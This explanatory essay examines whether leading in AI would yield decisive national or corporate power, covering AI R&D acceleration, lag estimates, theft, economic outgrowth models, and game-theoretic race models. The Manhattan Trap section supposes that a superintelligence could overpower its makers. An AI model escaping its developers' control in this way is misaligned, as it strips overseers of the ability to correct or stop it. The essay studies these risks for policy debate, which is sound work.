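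METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was more cautious, describing such self-improvement as possible but "not inevitable". It also reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Code output rose eightfold while progress roughly doubled, which suggests that writing code was not the main constraint on research, although the two figures cover different periods.

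Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and continued human involvement even where AI had automated parts of the work. In an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) notes that AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

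These statements conflict less if Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists build its successors, since AI can help with many steps without shortening the whole process much. Google's research may also have sped up in the weeks between the two statements. A chief executive describing product launches has more reason to sound impressive than engineers writing a safety report do. The October finding is better evidence because it came from a formal assessment.

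In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the popular forecasts are badly wrong. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimates that the best models of 1 September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. His central estimates for real research tasks are about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which are gaps of 133-fold and 177-fold. Comparing the same models on both measures cuts the gaps to 33-fold and 41-fold. Some of the tasks delegated to the agents may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration.

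### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lag by checking how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Those figures predate most of 2026's models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment spoke in an 80,000 Hours interview of American companies having only four months to sell a frontier model before an open-weight one undercuts it, but he was speaking informally and not reporting a measurement.

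If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a seven-month lead has about 3.4 times the capability of its rival. That advantage would matter in a war between otherwise equal forces, but it is far too small to dominate a nuclear power.

Comparing published models can also make a lag look shorter than it is. If an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese laboratory matches it in September, outsiders see a gap of four months, but the Chinese laboratory is eight months behind. It may also have unreleased models of its own.

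Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, thinks America's advantage in computing power matters more than its narrow lead in models. American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, according to his *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). A rival can copy a model much faster than it can build seven times as many data centres. The country's lead is therefore safer than that of any single American company, whose closest competitors can buy the same chips.

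### Copying, theft and physical limits

Sometimes a follower only needs to learn that something works. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer, it published a graph of that relationship. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even publishing this graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A company that sells access to its model also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs. It could refuse to sell access, but it would lose the income that pays for its research.

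Rivals can also steal the leader's technology. Sullivan and Feldman include espionage and leaked model weights among the ways a follower could catch up quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying could make any advantage short-lived.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects AI secrets to become harder to steal. Once AI systems replace human researchers, no person would know the important secrets, and rivals couldn't place a human spy among the researchers. The commenter also expects a country further into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. This is plausible if the leader stops relying on human researchers, but OpenAI and Google both still depend on them.

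How much theft helps depends on the speed of progress. Suppose spies need two months to steal the leader's newest model and get it running. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's best model will by then be only 1.26 times as capable as the stolen one. If it doubles every month, the leader's model will be four times as capable, a serious gap but far smaller than 64 times.

Physical limits could also slow the leader. A research project might take ten weeks, four for planning and coding and six for a training run. If AI reduced the four weeks to nothing, the project would still take six, so research would go at most 1.7 times as fast. To speed up research further, the AI would have to find experiments that need less computing, or help build more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic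 redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### From the best model to national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares past industrial revolutions and argues that countries rise much more by spreading a technology through their economies than by inventing it first. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more overall because it had many mechanical engineers who could bring new machines into ordinary factories. Japan later excelled at consumer electronics, but the United States benefited more from computers because it trained more people to use them across the economy.

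If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead at the frontier will make little difference to the balance of power, which will depend on decades of adoption. But people had to learn how to install and use the earlier technologies, and an AI system that could redesign a factory's software and train its workers might remove much of that delay. Ding's cases are therefore good evidence about AI that still needs skilled people to install and use it, but weaker evidence about superintelligence.

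Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect human institutions to determine the pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones.

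METR's tests of public models that month support the point about open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next requires similar judgement, so a laboratory could automate most of its coding and still depend on a few good scientists. That dependence may not last, given how quickly OpenAI's agents improved between March and October.

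Kahl, who sees several AI races rather than one, expects an "asymmetric" division of power. America could have the best language models while China puts cheaper and slightly weaker AI into more factories, vehicles and weapons. Someone who expects superintelligence could reply that a capable enough system would soon give whoever built it the lead in robots and factories too. Kahl's forecast is therefore most convincing if AI improves steadily, without an intelligence explosion.

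Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for anyone hoping to dominate another state. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a perfect missile defence possible. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that countermeasures could defeat both approaches, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues also cite him to support the point that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

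An attacker needs near-perfect results, because a single surviving missile submarine could destroy many cities. Suppose a country has ten of these submarines and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of destroying all ten. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it needs a 99.5% chance against each one. The chances might not be independent, because one breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet. But the defender could respond with decoys, more mobile launchers or more missiles, without having to match the attacker's AI.

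### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon built until then, in July 1945. It was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

The United States built the atomic bomb first, but it did not come to dominate the world. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States supplied the city by air. It had only thirteen atomic bombs in mid-1947, none of them assembled, so its lead did not immediately give it a force that could defeat the Soviet Union.

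The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had passed its secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Wang, who thinks China is behind in AI "but not by years", doubts that America could keep a monopoly on superintelligence any more than it could on the bomb.

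Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute points out that the value of being first depends on the kind of conflict. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that coming second or third mattered so much in the Cold War.

The comparison with atomic bombs understates the possible value of an AI lead. The bombs did not help American scientists design better ones, whereas an AI leader might use its AI to build better AI. A less restrained government might also have used its nuclear lead to attack the Soviet Union.

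In other ways, an AI monopoly would be harder to keep than the American nuclear monopoly was. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed enormous plants to make plutonium. A thief with a model's weights can copy them quickly, although running the model at scale still takes many chips. The US government could keep its bombs to itself, while AI companies make money by letting millions of people use their models. China also already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that a monopoly on a powerful technology does not automatically bring domination, but it cannot rule out domination by a system that keeps improving itself.

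### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than all others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Britain industrialised first, but other countries followed, so the example suggests a lasting advantage for a group of countries more than for a single country.

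Forethought's essay considers whether AI could let a leading country widen its lead. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought models this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant.

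If *k* is 0.01 and time is measured in years, an economy that starts at size 2 initially grows by 2% a year, and one that starts at size 1 grows by 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

Under the equation, the larger economy becomes infinite in year 50, so the equation has to stop being accurate before then. While it remains accurate, a modest difference in size grows into an overwhelming one.

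Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other three-quarters traded together, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. The United States and its allies already produce that much together. Forethought thinks America could also get there alone, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. Because a 25% share can't itself rise eightfold, the multiplication has to apply to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 25 to 75 to 200 to 75 and give America about 73%.

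Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. America, for example, would have to recreate the chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML builds. Forethought thinks a leader might accept a temporary loss in exchange for permanent dominance, particularly if its economy was doubling every year or faster.

The most serious objection is that technology spreads. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, which already have workers and machines. Those factories would build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. To stop this, Washington would have to block sales that made American companies richer. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a group of democracies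 extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. The Trump administration's export plan would work against such an effort.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled solar power in space could have vastly more energy than everyone else. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these unowned resources, since other countries would have strong reasons to resist.

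Forethought thinks a single company's chances are lower. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Before that monopoly ended, it would have to build more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world has, about $400 trillion worth. If it began with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought originally expected such capital to double about once a year after AGI, and at that rate passing $400 trillion would take nearly nine years. It later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the company might have AI well beyond AGI by then. A government would also have strong reasons to step in long before the company owned half the world's factories.

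### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a measure of research speed that every leading laboratory calculated in the same way and that included its unreleased models. Strong evidence for a lasting lead would be the leader gaining several months on its rivals with each new generation, even though they were also using AI in their research. If research kept getting faster but rivals stayed the same number of months behind, the leader's advantage in capability would still grow, though its lead in months would not. A shrinking lag would suggest that rivals were copying the leader's advances faster than it could extend its lead.

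A laboratory could also directly measure how much a six-month lead speeds up research by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others a model from six months earlier, then comparing how long they took to reach equally good results. A small difference would mean that a rival six months behind could do research almost as fast. The test should include open-ended work, such as choosing which experiments to run, because METR's 1.9 figure covers only well-defined tasks.

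The important evidence for or against Ding's argument would come from ordinary businesses. If productivity rose much faster in the country with the best models than in a country with similar engineers and slightly older models, having the best models would matter more than Ding expects.

Whether AI can overcome nuclear deterrence is much harder to settle in public, because governments keep secret where their submarines are and how good their missile defences are. A military could test its detection methods against its own submarines, but it couldn't rehearse destroying all of an enemy's forces at once, so even a government that believed it had a decisive advantage would be risking its cities on an untested plan.

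## What does belief in a decisive prize do to the racers' caution?

AI developers act on what they expect to win or lose, so belief in a decisive prize can make them careless even if no such prize exists. Formal models of AI races mostly support this worry, though in some the same belief gives rivals a reason to hold back. The numbers in these models are illustrations of an argument, not estimates of the real danger.

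### "Racing to the Precipice"

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model that much later work extends. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

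A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, for enmity, measures how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Belief in a decisive prize affects the race mainly by raising *e*, because a team that expects the winner to dominate everyone has more reason to dread losing.

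Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8, the other has 0.6, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.4. To beat that, the follower must cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it almost a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success it values at 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.2, so the follower has no reason to lower its safety to win. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would have a reason to do so, so the leader stays at 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

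If enmity (*e*) rises to 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and will take almost any gamble to prevent it. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling enmity therefore doubles the lead a team needs to be equally careful.

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. With two teams and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, their formulas give these results:

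| What each team knows | Risk if *e* = 0.5 | Risk if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell where it stands doesn't know whether cutting corners would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close both have a reason to cut corners. Whether also knowing the rival's capability makes the risk worse depends on the model's parameter values. If capabilities range up to 2 and *e* is 1, the risk is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know their rival's.

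Extra teams usually add to the danger. When nobody knows any team's capability, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two equal teams and a fifth of the time with five. Each team therefore expects less harm from its own carelessness, and at *e* = 1 the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

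Such a race can also be wasteful, because in the 50% result both teams halve their precautions and each still has an even chance of winning.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that teams choose their safety level once, that the highest score always wins, and that every precaution slows a team down. Some safety work makes AI more useful to customers, so the real trade-off between safety and speed may be less severe. It could also be worse, since Armstrong and colleagues exclude teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

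### How much a small lead decides

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 98% when *m* is 20.

Decisiveness is different from the size of the prize. Someone could expect an enormous prize but think luck will decide who gets it, in which case cutting corners achieves little. People who believe in a winner-take-all outcome usually think both that the prize is huge and that a small lead is enough to win it. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that higher decisiveness generally makes a race more dangerous.

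They also qualify the warning about knowledge. States that learn they are far apart compete less, though they may drastically reduce safety if they learn they are close. Knowing a rival's capability in addition to one's own increases the danger only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, this happens when *m* reaches 6.

The atomic bomb illustrates what happens when research becomes more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more on the work, and later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues still had some fear that it would ignite the atmosphere. Fear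 of Germany could explain much of this without any change in decisiveness. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the space race with South Africa's nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, pushed the American satellite programme forward. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and did not set off a similar race. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, and a failed satellite launch did not threaten the whole world.

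### When a larger lead makes the leader safer

In the 2013 model, a larger known lead always makes the leader more careful, until it takes every precaution. This result depends on the follower giving up once a gamble is no longer worth taking.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile follower may use it while still behind, because the gamble may be its only chance to win. Emery-Xu and his co-authors summarise the result by saying that a larger gap between the rivals reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high.

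A larger lead therefore makes the leader safer if the leader knows it is ahead, spends the lead on precautions, and faces a follower that cannot or will not gamble. Belief in a decisive prize makes the last condition less likely to hold. A government that tells its rival that the loser will lose everything gives that rival a reason to take risks when it is behind.

The leader could instead make losing the race less bad for the follower. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower falls within certain ranges.

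### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares the prize for building AGI with the danger of accelerating its development. In its model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and exactly one builds AGI. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

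Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two countries that make the same choice have an even chance of coming first, while a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance. One country's expected payoffs depend on the shared cost:

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |
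| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, each does best by matching its rival's choice, which makes it a coordination game. Both countries then prefer mutual restraint, but each has to trust the other to hold back.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the expected gain is 16. If the drawbacks of accelerating outweigh that gain, the country does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. If it comes to believe that the loser gets nothing, winning is worth 100 more than losing, and the expected gain rises to 20. When the drawbacks are between 16 and 20, belief in a decisive prize can therefore turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in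 the technology.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. With a cost of 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of that is 10% a round and each country sticks to one policy, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least 0.67 more than acceleration in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. It is unclear why restraint would earn more before AGI arrives, since better models usually bring in more money.

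The table assumes that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This assumption favors racing because a country gains no safety by holding back against a rival that is already racing. If a second careless project adds to the danger, restraint is worth more than the table implies. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

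*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, ties two rivals' ability to sustain a pause to the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, they can sustain a pause once that chance exceeds 10%. If the harm would only equal the benefit of winning, the chance has to exceed 50%. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about racing because one of them expects a much bigger prize.

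### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts two assumptions that might lead the United States to race should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous, even for the country that is ahead. The assumptions are that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put survival first.

One danger is war. If China believes that an American superintelligence would leave it at America's mercy, it has a strong reason to act before the system is ready. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible if the leader in the race can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. A bigger expected prize makes such an attack more likely.

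The other two dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are losing control of the superintelligence and undermining liberal democracy. An AI that could overpower a foreign army might also overpower its makers, who would have had little time during the race to prevent it. Whoever controlled a system strong enough to dominate other countries might no longer need to obey courts or voters at home.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident the other would too. This argument is strongest against people who fully believe in a decisive prize, because someone who expects only a modest advantage has less reason to fear a preventive war, though also less reason to race. The argument is weaker against a government that thinks it can win secretly or control superintelligence easily. It also doesn't explain how either country could check that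 the other has paused.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of racing can accept all these dangers and still argue, as Aschenbrenner did, that somebody has to be far enough ahead to slow down. They can also argue that safety research may depend on having advanced models, because researchers may not learn how to control a very capable system by studying a weak one, and because capable AI could do some of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out these arguments before rejecting the case for racing.

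Suppose racing brings a dangerous level of AI two years closer and gives the leader a six-month lead, all of which it spends on safety. The leader has lost two years of preparation and gained six months with better models. The trade is worthwhile only if those six months are at least as productive as the two lost years. They could be, since advanced AI might speed up safety research enormously. But the leader must also stop racing as planned, when its models are more valuable than ever and its rivals are catching up.

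Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a profit-seeking leader might pause. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is high enough, one stable outcome is that the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety and waits for either safety or its rival to catch up, while the follower keeps racing. When the risk is low, both firms race.

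In this model, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, with no finish line or final prize. Ordinary competition can therefore be enough to cause a race, so persuading AI companies that nobody will win permanently might make them less hurried without making them stop.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The 2013 paper found that ignorance is safest, but its teams choose only once, while these firms can keep adjusting. When rivals can respond to each other, being able to see a broken promise helps deter it.

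### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes the effect of the prize from another cause of haste. Each laboratory gets the benefits of moving faster but bears only part of the danger, so it would move too fast even without a prize.

In Gan's main example, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between those risks, but the result depends on which cause Gan removes first. The average over both orders is a fairer figure, and by that measure the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. If the risk at full speed is only 25%,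 the prize's average share is 44%.

Those percentages depend heavily on how Gan set up the example. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then makes the prize strong enough to account for whatever part of that choice the model's other motives can't explain. Real laboratories may also hurry because their staff enjoy the work or their investors want revenue.

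A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, companies publish late and keep secrets, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

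### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests a harsher way to discourage racing. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Schmidt and Wang had both spent years urging America to win the AI competition.

In the RAND example, with a shared cost of 10, racing alone is worth 66 and mutual restraint is worth 60. If successful sabotage returned the racer to an even chance of coming first but left the cost in place, racing alone would be worth only 50. The threat of sabotage would then deter a rational country that thought sabotage had more than a 37.5% chance of succeeding.

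The calculation leaves out retaliation. Bombing a data centre could start a war, and so could a cyberattack if the victim mistook it for something larger. Each side would also have to know what the other was building, or it might attack a harmless project and miss a dangerous one. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence may have a role, but they count preventive war among the main dangers of racing.

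Belief in a decisive prize makes a threat to attack anyone who races more credible, because a government is more likely to risk war if it thinks losing the race would be permanent. The belief therefore discourages racing only by making an attack more likely if somebody races anyway.

### Giving up rules for speed

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, applies similar reasoning to regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. If several countries drop oversight, each accepts more danger and none gains a lasting advantage.

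Abiri thinks the sacrifice can make sense only if the extra speed creates a durable lead, the rules slow innovation, and the country is safer overall without those rules. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence that a lead in published models can disappear quickly, but a gap in test scores doesn't measure lead time, and the comparison predates the recent acceleration in AI research.

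He argues that rules need not slow innovation, partly by pointing to environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create Tesla and BYD. Clear rules can also reduce uncertainty about who is liable for harm. The comparison with cars is suggestive, but whether a safety rule slows development depends on the rule. Environmental standards gave carmakers a reason to invent cleaner vehicles, while a pause before releasing an AI model is a delay.

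Abiri expects deregulation to first help adversaries spread disinformation, then make biological weapons easier to build, and finally lead countries to deploy AGI they can't control. A safety rule can therefore be worth having even if it slows AI development somewhat. His strongest point is that a government has to count these dangers as losses to national security, instead of treating safety and security as competing goals.

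### What people did in a race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The more often players chose unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

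The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people often copied their opponents. In their fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one, other things being equal.

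The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safely, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, those further ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

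The experiment also tests only part of the theory. The setback hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. And the researchers kept the competition the same for every group, so they could not see whether a more decisive prize made people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments that come closer to that question, though they were not about AI. People in them often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. A direct test would give the loser a share of the prize in some pairs and nothing in others, and let one player's carelessness wipe out both players' winnings.

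## Does the public share the belief, and does it change what people will accept?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but pollsters have rarely asked whether they think the leader takes everything. They have asked far more often whether people would accept stricter rules or slower progress. Most would, although support seems to weaken if that means falling behind China.

### Three messages about an arms race

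The closest thing to a causal test is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), which tested how 2,000 American adults responded to different arguments about military AI. It was done for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, and came out in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. All the participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of 510 read nothing more, while the others each read one of three messages.

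The nationalist message argued for staying ahead. It quoted a leaked memo from a senior National Security Council official warning that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put the country on a path to getting there first. The other two messages warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control. One ended with Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and the other with Stephen Hawking's view that AI posed grave dangers but that researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

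Everyone then responded to two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other called for cooperation with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. The answers in the survey's *Appendix B* give these levels of agreement:

| Message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
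|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 46% |
| Danger, with Musk's warning | 46% | 50% |
| Danger, with Hawking's warning | 50% | 51% |

The argument for staying ahead of China barely changed opinion, and support for military AI fell slightly among people who read it. Only the message with Musk's warning had a statistically significant effect, which Zhang and Dafoe report as a 27% drop in agreement with investment in military AI.

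The 27% refers to a fall in the average score. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from 2 (strongly agree) to −2 (strongly disagree) and replaced "don't know" with the overall average (*Appendix A*). The control group scores about 0.61 and the people who read Musk's warning about 0.45, which is 27% lower before rounding. If the scale had run from 1 to 5, the same answers would have averaged 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. On either scale, the message moved the average answer by about a sixth of the distance between "somewhat agree" and "neither agree nor disagree".

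Even that small effect may be partly due to chance. Testing three messages against two statements makes six comparisons, and six independent comparisons with no real effect would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. Oddly, Hawking's version had no effect, although it described the danger in the same words until the final quotation. Perhaps the phrase "World War Three" made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the fear.

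A bigger limitation is that the control group had also read about an arms race. The experiment therefore tests whether an extra argument changes the minds of people who have already heard the race narrative, not how the narrative itself affects them. The nationalist message also did not explain what China would gain by "getting there first".

People did not treat arming and cooperating as opposites. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other and 0 would mean no relationship. According to *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among people who read Musk's warning, so even they mostly saw the two policies as compatible.

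### Newer tests

America's New Majority Project found a much larger effect in an undated poll that asked people the same question twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. In a note on how to use the data, the group advises that the threat "can soften support for restrictions".

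The poll had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this shift came from the argument about China. Some people change their answers when a pollster repeats a question, particularly if they can guess what the pollster hopes to hear. But the shift is big enough to take seriously. It may have been larger than in the 2019 experiment because these people first answered without any reminder of an arms race. Half of them still wanted limits after hearing about the threat.

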